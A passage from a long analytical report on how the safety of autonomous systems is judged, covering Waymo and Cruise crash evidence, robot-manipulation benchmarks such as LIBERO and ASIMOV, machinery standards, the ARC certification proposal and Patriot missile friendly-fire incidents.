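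Fleets have grown well beyond what Kalra and Paddock assumed. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its total in March was just over 220 million, according to Quartz (2026), so it now drives about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace it would reach 578 million miles in less than two years and 11 billion in more than fifty.

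### What breaks the bound

The calculation treats all the miles as trials of one unchanging car. A company that drives 50 million miles a quarter and replaces its software every quarter never has more than 50 million miles on any version. Even if a version causes no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on its death rate is 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in RAND's calculation. To count the earlier miles, the company has to show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. That is hard for rare failures, since an update can fix a hundred common mistakes and introduce one that occurs once in 20 million miles.

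Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for firm conclusions, and that researchers have long combined data on different manufacturers' emergency brakes to measure the technology's effect. Pooling is a fair way to measure Waymo's record so far, but it doesn't show whether the next release is safe. Waymo says it answers that question with a separate safety case, its name for an assurance case.

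New routes cause a similar problem. A company can reweight its results for a different mix of roads, as the museum did for thin and thick cups, but only if it has results for each kind of road. None of Waymo's cities in the current data gets appreciable snow. n is therefore zero for driving in snow, and miles driven without a failure in Phoenix put no upper limit on the failure rate in snow.

The miles also aren't independent. A fleet could reach 275 million by covering the same 10,000 miles of street 27,500 times. That would test those streets thoroughly but give little evidence about how the cars would handle a junction they had never driven through. The cars also share software and its faults, as the felling machines do.

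Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety before release by test driving alone, and called for simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes as well. Such tests are already good at exposing bad systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A system with that crash rate has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 miles without a crash, so a regulator could refuse it a licence without requiring 275 million miles of testing.

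### Why disengagements don't measure safety

Because deaths are so rare, a measure based on more common events is appealing. For years, California's disengagement reports gave the press and the public a convenient one. A disengagement happens when the automation hands control to the human test driver or the driver takes over from it. Companies testing cars in California had to report their disengagements and test miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Dividing one by the other gives a number that looks like a safety score.

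Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain why the rate from the DMV reports is not a sound comparison between companies. The DMV collected the reports to follow each permit holder's testing and does not present them as comparisons. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and the reports left out simulation, private roads and driving in other states. The rate therefore depends on where and how a company tests as well as on how well its car drives.

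Ranking companies by disengagement rate can be badly misleading. In a hypothetical example, one company tests on wide suburban roads, tells its drivers to intervene only when a crash is imminent, and records one disengagement per 20,000 miles. Another tests downtown at rush hour, tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and records one per 1,000 miles. The second company may have the better software and is certainly testing it more carefully, but its disengagement rate is twenty times higher. A company could improve its score by telling its drivers to wait longer, which would make the testing more dangerous. The measure also stops applying once the driver leaves the car, because nobody is there to take over.

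Crash reports are closer to what a licensing authority cares about. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required operators to report crashes. But Lin and colleagues point out that the database of these reports contains several entries for some crashes, may include unverified information and doesn't record mileage. A company with ten times as many cars can file more reports even if each car is safer. Lin and colleagues propose a framework in which evaluators start with the claim they hope to support, then specify the outcome, exposure, conditions and comparison group it requires. They have not tested this framework.

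### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars drive, so researchers can calculate their crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of its eleven crash types. Waymo reports reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians, 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% at intersections.

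Waymo has since applied the same methods to its 271.3 million miles and posted the results online. The human baseline comes from police reports and traffic estimates for the same areas and excludes freeways.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

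The figures in the bottom row imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If that baseline is exact, three crashes are compatible with a reduction of about 85% to 99%.

Some outcomes remain unsettled even with this many miles. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, and 19 secondary crashes of that severity, against 30 expected. Neither difference is statistically significant. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths and doesn't report them as a separate outcome. For now, it offers a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This result is encouraging, but it depends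 on the simulation being realistic, and a simulation based on human drivers' crashes can't show the kinds that only software would have.

Waymo employees produced most of this evidence, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried one out for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint covering about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Operators must report even tiny scrapes, whereas human drivers often don't call the police about much larger crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident reported by Waymo and other companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They excluded 78% of the 736 incidents as too minor. The remaining incidents included 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver.

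| Crashes | Number for Waymo | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that people would probably report | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Waymo hits another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

A relative rate of 1 would mean that Waymo's cars crash as often as human drivers. The top three intervals lie well below 1. The one for cyclists runs from a large improvement to nearly four times the human rate, so three crashes settle nothing. (Waymo's larger dataset has 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected, which suggests that the true rate is low.)

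There were no deaths in the Waymo miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but this is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, an average of 1.1 per 50 million miles. A car that was only as safe would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

### Disputes over the comparison

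How safe the cars appear depends on which drivers they are compared with. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and a critic can reasonably say that a licensed machine should beat a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate than the human average doesn't make a car "safe", and regard both comparisons as legitimate. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate sober drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that compared Waymo with a narrower group, human drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower, close to the 92% reduction against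 all drivers.

The human baseline behind these percentages is also uncertain. Waymo's own injury crash rate varies little between its cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but its human baseline runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the difference between a 71% reduction in Phoenix and a 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the human figures. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury crash rate for San Francisco at only 1.27. The gap is partly because Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area without that adjustment, and also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes. The two methods produce very different absolute rates, but across all cities they give almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82%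 and 81%, which is probably the best reason to believe the overall result.

Another complaint is that Waymo chooses easy places to drive. Analysts quoted by Quartz note that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo partly addresses this by weighting for location, but it can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The results hold for the cities and roads in the data, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, limits them similarly, saying in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

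Empty cars make the injury figures harder to interpret. A car on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Only 19% of the crashes with empty cars went beyond property damage, compared with 45% of those with occupied cars. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in injuries comes from empty seats.

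Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis could offset some of the benefit by adding traffic. But at an 82% lower crash rate, the total number of injury crashes would rise only if a fleet drove more than five miles for each human mile it replaced.

There is much less evidence about other companies. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate comparable rates for them because only Waymo released enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file federal reports. This can show that a company has an unusually large share of crashes at intersections, for example, but not whether it crashes more often than human drivers.

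### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had permits from two California agencies. The DMV allowed its cars on the road without a driver, and in August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. An applicant for the DMV's deployment permit had to define the conditions in which its vehicles would operate, describe its testing and certify that, based on those tests, it was satisfied its vehicles were safe for public roads. The DMV therefore relied heavily on the company's evidence and the company's assessment of it.

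There were some signs of trouble before October. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates within San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The sample was small, since Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after one.

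Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and said nothing about what it did next. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. After an investigation, a law firm hired by Cruise concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

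On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business the following year.

This event would hardly have changed a mileage comparison. It counts as one injury crash whether the car stays where it stopped or drives on with the person beneath it, and one crash is far too few to estimate a rate. But it was strong evidence about the design, because every Cruise car ran software that could make the same mistake after a collision, so it would have made no sense to wait for enough repetitions to calculate a rate.

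The dispute over the video was just as damaging, because when a regulator relies on a company's own account of its tests, doubt about one part is reason to doubt the rest.

### How authorities decide on permits

California issues permits in stages. A company tests with a human driver in the car, then without one, and then applies to the DMV for deployment. It needs separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Each stage exposes the public to a little more risk and gives regulators evidence for the next decision. The miles driven in a test stage can reveal common faults before the fleet grows, but they can't prove that a car is safe. A million miles without an injury crash would still be consistent with a rate of three per million, about four times the rate of reported injuries in RAND's calculation. Lin and colleagues report that California's revised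 rules now require companies to supply more safety information than the old disengagement system did.

Under US federal law, by contrast, NHTSA does not license driving software before a company uses it. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. A company that wants to leave out required equipment, such as controls for a human driver, may need an exemption. Otherwise NHTSA acts mainly once vehicles are on the road, by collecting crash reports, investigating defects and ordering recalls. In June 2025 it raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues welcome the change but also want companies to report their mileage monthly, broken down by place and by whether a human was supervising.

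Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be authorised as self-driving in advance, and a company must take legal responsibility for how it drives. Where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for the driving, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Ministers must set safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to falsify or withhold safety information, which is directly relevant to disputes like the one between the DMV and Cruise. Much of the scheme depends on further regulations, and the government has said it plans to have it fully in place in the second half of 2027.

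The British standard is stricter than the average Waymo uses, because careful and competent drivers are by definition not drunk or texting. It is also harder to test, because if nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, no crash count can show that a car matches them. The authority will then also have to rely on scenario tests and expert judgement.

### Whether waiting costs lives

A strict standard can also do harm. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that cars allowed onto the road early would improve faster and save more lives overall, but also that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves later compared releasing cars only 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting for cars 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, early release saved more lives.

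A simplified version shows what the result depends on. Suppose driverless cars do a tenth of US driving, and human drivers would kill about 4,000 people a year over the same distance. The alternative is to keep the cars off the road for ten years, until they are 90% safer. If the early cars improve, they do so steadily.

| Early cars at release | The same cars after ten years | Lives saved in ten years by early release |
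|---|---|---|
| 10% safer than humans | 90% safer | 20,000 |
| 10% more dangerous | 90% safer | 16,000 |
| 10% safer | No improvement | 4,000 |
| 10% more dangerous | No improvement | −4,000 |

Improvement matters more than the starting point. Cars that start out slightly worse than human drivers still save thousands of lives if they get better quickly, although they kill some people in the first year who would otherwise have lived. If they never improve, early release leads to more deaths. The table also leaves out the backlash. Teoh and colleagues say that two notorious crashes, one involving a Cruise car and the other an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, were enough to shut down both programmes. A premature release that ends a programme also loses all the later benefits.

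Showing that a car is 10% safer than human drivers, measured by deaths, would take about 51 billion miles of driving by RAND's own formula. About 500 people would die in crashes over that distance, compared with about 560 if humans had driven. So an authority can't confirm before release that the cars are 10% safer, as the argument for early release requires. Measuring injuries instead would take about 720 million miles, but this works only if deaths fall along with injuries. The authority can limit the harm from cars that turn out to be worse by starting with a small fleet and letting it grow as results come in, but this saves fewer lives if the cars are better.

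The assumption that the cars are already safer than the average driver now has good support for Waymo in its current cities, at least for injuries. Holding them back there until they are nearly perfect would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. Waymo's record can't be used to judge a newcomer with different software and no published mileage, so the harm from delaying that company's cars is unknown.

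## Robots that handle objects and work near people

Developers of robots that pick things up usually have a simulator score and a few dozen trials on a real arm, which is far less evidence than Waymo's 271 million miles of driving.

The most ambitious of these robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and output movements for the arm and gripper. Researchers call a trained controller of this kind a policy. Most of them test their policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks that *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as the field's de facto standard.

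LIBERO's four main suites have ten tasks each. In each episode, the simulator places the objects, the policy moves the arm for a limited number of steps, and a program checks whether the objects ended up in the right places. The score is the share of episodes that succeed, often over 50 episodes per task, and the leading policies now score above 95%. But the policies are tested on the same tasks they were trained on, and Zhou and colleagues point out that only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see.

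Reporting practices can inflate a policy's score a little more. *MemoryVLA* (2025) evaluated its model after every 1,000 training steps and reported the LIBERO result from the best checkpoint. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of them is usually slightly inflated by chance.

### What 19 successes in 20 trials establish

Trials on a real robot are slow, because somebody has to put the objects back each time. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) used 20 per condition. Suppose a robot succeeds in 19 of them. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate p at which 19 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

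20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.751.

The upper end is the rate at which 19 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.999.

A robot that succeeds in 19 of 20 trials may have a true failure rate anywhere from one in nearly 800 to one in four, based on a 95% confidence interval. A rival that succeeds in 16 of 20 isn't clearly worse, because two equally reliable robots with five failures between them would show a gap at least that wide about a third of the time.

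Simulation can provide enough trials for a precise estimate. A score of 95% over 2,000 simulated episodes has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 94% to 96%. But the score only measures how the policy performs in that simulator, with the layouts tested.

A success rate also doesn't measure how the robot completed the task. A run can count as a success even if the arm scraped the cup along the wall on the way to the right shelf. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) therefore compares the movements in successful runs to check for deterioration that the success rate may not show.

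### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues modified LIBERO by changing the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the tasks themselves and the surroundings. They tested three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, over 50 episodes per task. All three had scored above 90% on the original tasks, but they scored zero in some of the new settings.

In one failure, a policy told to pick up the salad dressing picked up a tin of soup that stood in its place. When the dressing was removed and nothing replaced it, the arm closed its gripper on air. When the instruction was a string of random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

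*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) splits the public LIBERO-PRO results by whether a change leaves the old movement usable or requires a new one.

| Policy | New appearance or wording | New positions or task | Overall, including new surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95% | 0% | 52% |
| π0 | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 11% | 53% |

OpenVLA handles nearly all the changes that don't affect the movement, but none of those that do. An authority that saw only the last column might think it handles change about half the time.

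Some of the zeros for changed tasks may be due to a fault in the testing. Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual test software reads the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. The policy then receives the old instruction and is marked as failing if it carries it out. The two researchers couldn't establish which published results have this fault. In a rerun posted in an online issue thread, π0.5 received the correct instruction and succeeded in 26% of the changed tasks, compared with 1% on the leaderboard.

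Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, corrected the instructions and still found a large drop. With swapped positions or a changed task, the success rates of the policies π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 were at least 42 percentage points lower than normal in every suite. They also labelled what π0.5 did in 381 altered episodes. In 69% it did something familiar, usually the original task or another from its training, and only 4% ended in incoherent movement. When asked to put a plate on the cabinet, for instance, it neatly put a bowl there. This seems worse for safety than fumbling, because a supervisor watching from a distance may not notice the mistake.

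Researchers disagree about the cause of the high scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to rote memory of movements and layouts. Chen, Hou and colleagues found that the policy followed the target when they moved it by 10 cm, so it wasn't replaying fixed coordinates. But when they swapped two objects and also shifted them, it tracked the wrong object to its new position. An authority can refuse to license the robot without knowing which explanation is right, but a developer needs to know in order to fix it.

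### Camera, lighting and wording

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on tasks altered in seven ways. The results below are for four of the policies that scored above 90% on the unaltered tasks.

| Policy | Unaltered | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
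| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 80.1% | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 34.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 70.4% |

When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success in one suite barely changed. When they named a different target, it mostly went for the old one. A policy that ignores language can pass a rewording test, as can one that understands paraphrases, so OpenVLA-OFT's apparent success with reworded instructions doesn't show that it understands them. Naming a different object in the instruction distinguishes the two kinds of policy.

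The name of a test can also mislead. π0.5 scores 86% for object layout on LIBERO-Plus but averages 21% for object positions on LIBERO-PRO. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) explains that the scores differ because LIBERO-Plus shifts the target and adds distracting objects, while LIBERO-PRO makes objects swap places. A manufacturer could truthfully call its robot "robust to layout changes" based on the easier test.

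The same model can get very different results on the same test. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists π0 twice in its LIBERO-Plus table, with overall scores of 53.6% and, in a rerun, 69.4%. The results differ most when the camera has moved, at 13.8% and 61.0% respectively.

### Newer tests and newer policies

Later benchmarks add faults that occur while the robot is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has 20 of these, such as an object that moves mid-task or a camera that fails, alongside 22 changes made before the robot starts. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interferes with the robot's sense of its own position and delays or drops its commands. The study ran 93,800 episodes.

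| Benchmark | Policies | Success on unaltered tasks | Average success with changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes before the run | 17 | 63.8% to 98.5% | 33.9% to 71.2% |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes during the run | 17 | 63.8% to 98.5% | 35.3% to 81.8% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 7 | 79% to 97% | 39.7% to 62.7% |

The policies' ranking also changes. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, a policy called FastWAM scores higher than π0.5 on the unaltered tasks (97.8% to 93.3%) but lower when things change during the run (70.1% to 73.8%). The rankings on the rebuilt ImageNet were more stable.

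A company choosing between the two would need to know how often objects move in its own kitchen or warehouse.

In LIBERO-MOR, faults familiar to factory engineers greatly reduced the policies' success. The policies kept on average only 48% of their normal success when the robot's commands arrived late, and 39% when there were errors in the gripper's measured position.

Newer policies do better on the older tests. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, but only 60.9% with the camera moved and 58.4% with a new layout. RageVLA, from the company Ragento, reaches 72% on LIBERO-PRO, against 53% for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal trained it on demonstrations with randomly rearranged objects, and they say it recognises only LIBERO's objects and has never run on a real robot.

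Some of this progress may come from fitting policies to the tests. *Is Success All You Need?* notes that the developers of one policy, VLANeXt, tried many designs and kept the recipe with the best LIBERO-Plus score. *Libra-VLA* (2026) separates policies trained on LIBERO-Plus's own training set from those that first encountered its changes during testing.

The tests can also understate a robot's ability by including tasks it cannot physically complete. In one LIBERO-PRO series, the target object moves up to 35 cm. Singh and Kanjilal found that at the largest distance along one axis, the object was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In that setting, RageVLA succeeded in 44.5% of all episodes but 83% of those that were possible to complete.

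### Whether the simulator predicts the real robot

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), Li, Hsu and colleagues built simulated copies of real test scenes and ran the same policies in both. For a Google robot, the correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.92 over three kinds of task. That is high, but it comes from only six policies, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.99.

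Much of the agreement also came from two weak policies that failed both in simulation and in reality. On the task of picking up a drinks can, with 75 real trials per policy, the simulator ranked the best three policies in reverse order. The policy with the highest real success rate, 92%, came third in simulation with 71%. The real differences among those three were small enough to be chance, so the reversal doesn't prove that the simulator misranks good policies. But a developer can rely on such a simulator to rule out a bad policy more than an authority can rely on it to estimate a good policy's failure rate.

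More recent comparisons are even smaller. *ΔWAM* reports results for π0.5 and FastWAM in two altered simulations and on real arms. π0.5 leads by 85.7% to 51.5% in the first simulation, but FastWAM leads by 72.7% to 58.6% in the second. On the four real tasks with average scores for both models, π0.5 is ahead in two, FastWAM is slightly ahead in one, and they tie in the other. Each real score averages only three trials per condition, so these results don't clearly show which simulation better predicts how the models compare on real arms.

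Chen, Hou and colleagues retrained policies on demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes. In simulation, success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, success at new positions rose from 3 in 40 trials to 35 in 40. The gain on the real arm could not have been predicted from the gain in simulation. With only 40 trials, the results after retraining are consistent with a true success rate from about 73% to 96%.

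Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a completed run shows that something is feasible, but not how often it works. The same distinction applies to the videos robot companies publish.

### Whether the model recognises danger

None of these tests is about injury. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks are. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, describe the three parts of the second version, ASIMOV-2.0:

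- **Injury:** the model reads or watches a scene and judges the physical risk and how severe an injury could be.
- **Constraints:** the model receives limits for a particular robot body, such as how far it can reach or how hard it may push, and has to respect them.
- **Video:** the model watches a situation develop and has to notice the danger.

The violation rate, a central measure, is the share of cases in which a model breaks a constraint. According to Eide and Holt, every major model tested had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to combine the limits of a robot's body with physics and images. Those models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now more than a year old, so current models may do better. Google DeepMind introduced a newer version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026.

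ASIMOV tests the model's judgement without any robot arm touching a person, so a low violation rate would leave many physical risks unmeasured. The model may correctly answer that a robot mustn't press harder than 50 newtons, while a worn joint or a miscalibrated sensor makes the arm press with 80. Eide and Holt note that the benchmark doesn't capture sensor-fusion errors, inaccurate motors or compounding disturbances. It also doesn't cover a shift of several hours, during which a lens gets dirty and a battery runs down.

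### What machinery safety certifies

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers the installation around it, because the same arm is more dangerous holding a blade than a sponge. Engineers who certify these robots first list the ways a machine can hurt someone, such as by crushing or trapping them or by starting unexpectedly. They then reduce each hazard with guards, speed limits, force limits or stopping functions.

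Force limits for robots that may touch people depend on the part of the body. A 2016 technical specification, whose guidance the 2025 edition absorbed, allows a sustained force of 140 newtons on the hand but 65 on the face. The museum's crusher squeezes with 60 newtons, so it could break every antique cup in the building without exceeding either limit.

A common reliability target for stopping functions, Performance Level d, requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take about three million hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the dangerous failure rate from the failure rates of the components, the duplication of circuits and the share of faults that the system detects in itself. They can do this because a stopping circuit is simple, but nobody has comparable failure data for the parts of a neural network.

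The usual solution is to keep the learned policy out of the safety function. A separate controller monitors speed and force and stops the arm if either exceeds its limit, whatever the policy commands. This protects people from being crushed even if the policy scores poorly on the LIBERO benchmark, but it does not stop a robot from handing a patient the wrong medicine at a safe speed and force.

Cutting the power also works less well as a safety measure for robots that balance. It usually makes a bolted-down arm safer, but a humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto someone. Eide and Holt list a separate standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft. Companies are already deploying humanoids before the standard is final. Agility Robotics reports commercial use of its humanoid Digit in warehouses, and 1X is shipping its NEO robot to homes.

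The European Union's new Machinery Regulation is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment for certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A model that only decides how to grasp a cup, while a conventional controller enforces the force limit, would not fall into that category. The regulation alone therefore won't require anyone to show that the robot does its job well.

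### The ARC proposal

Eide and Holt want to connect these kinds of evidence. Their company, Wybe Labs, published ARC (Autonomous Robotics Compliance) as a preprint in September 2026. It has three layers:

1. **The model.** The exact version that the company wants to deploy takes ASIMOV-Agentic, with scenarios suited to the job.
2. **The whole robot.** Independent assessors score it on eight abilities, including planning, self-correction and knowing when to refuse. Wybe Labs calls this scheme CRAB.
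3. **The job.** The site operator and a named person authorise one robot to do one class of task at one site. Wybe Labs calls this scheme LEA.

In ARC, a robot must pass the benchmark to get permission to work, but passing isn't enough. Permission to carry boxes in a warehouse doesn't cover carrying trays in a care home, and experience in care homes doesn't count towards permission for private houses. Permission lapses if performance falls, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it automatically.

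Eide and Holt's worked example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. Its made-up scores average 857, but its score for coping with unfamiliar situations is 720, below the minimum of 750. Despite its high average, the robot may therefore work only under supervision while the home collects evidence. This is a better use of scores than LIBERO-PRO's overall figure.

Before it can work more independently, the robot must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in 400 hours. But even 400 hours without an intervention would be consistent with a true rate as high as 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate. The care home would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention to show that the robot meets the limit.

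ARC also overstates what one piece of its evidence shows. Eide and Holt describe a resident who asks the robot for insulin, which it has no authority to give, and cite ASIMOV's 30% violation rate as proof that models fail such tests. ASIMOV's constraints concern the physical limits of a robot's body, so a model's compliance with them doesn't show whether it would hand over the insulin.

Eide and Holt call ARC a proposal for testing, not an established certification system, and say its thresholds are not empirically validated. CRAB does not yet have a full method for building scenarios or checking whether two assessors would give the same score. Comments on LEA are open until 30 November 2026.

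## Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's review before fielding

The care home in Eide and Holt's example keeps its robot under supervision until it has more evidence. The Patriot air-defence system also had human supervisors when American forces took it into Iraq in 2003. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

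### What the Patriot crews could check

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the Tornado published its findings in 2004. As the jet descended towards its base, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

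The crew had about a minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but no answer came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery's communications set was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

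The crew were a weak check on the computer because almost everything they knew about the object came from the system whose output they were supposed to review.

US Central Command found that Patriot had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the events in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, commanders had ordered launchers to stay on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers switched to "ready", but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

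The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. The panel judged the system a success against ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable one in nine engagements. But Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, and this war combined a handful of missiles with 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The panel estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At an error rate of one in a million, two million such observations would be expected to produce two shootdowns.

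Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. To show that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a shootdown, by the 3/*n* rule, which is more than any peacetime exercise was likely to include.

Several transfer assumptions failed together. Nine good results against missiles did not show whether the system would spare friendly aircraft, and heavy missile attacks did not represent airspace crowded with allied jets. The battery that hit the Tornado also lacked equipment that its crew would normally have relied on, so it was not the system the Army had meant to field.

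More testing alone might not have saved the three airmen, because existing evidence of problems hadn't changed how the Army used Patriot. The Defense Science Board noted that the electronic identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had also revealed misclassified tracks, and that later software upgrades had not properly dealt with them.

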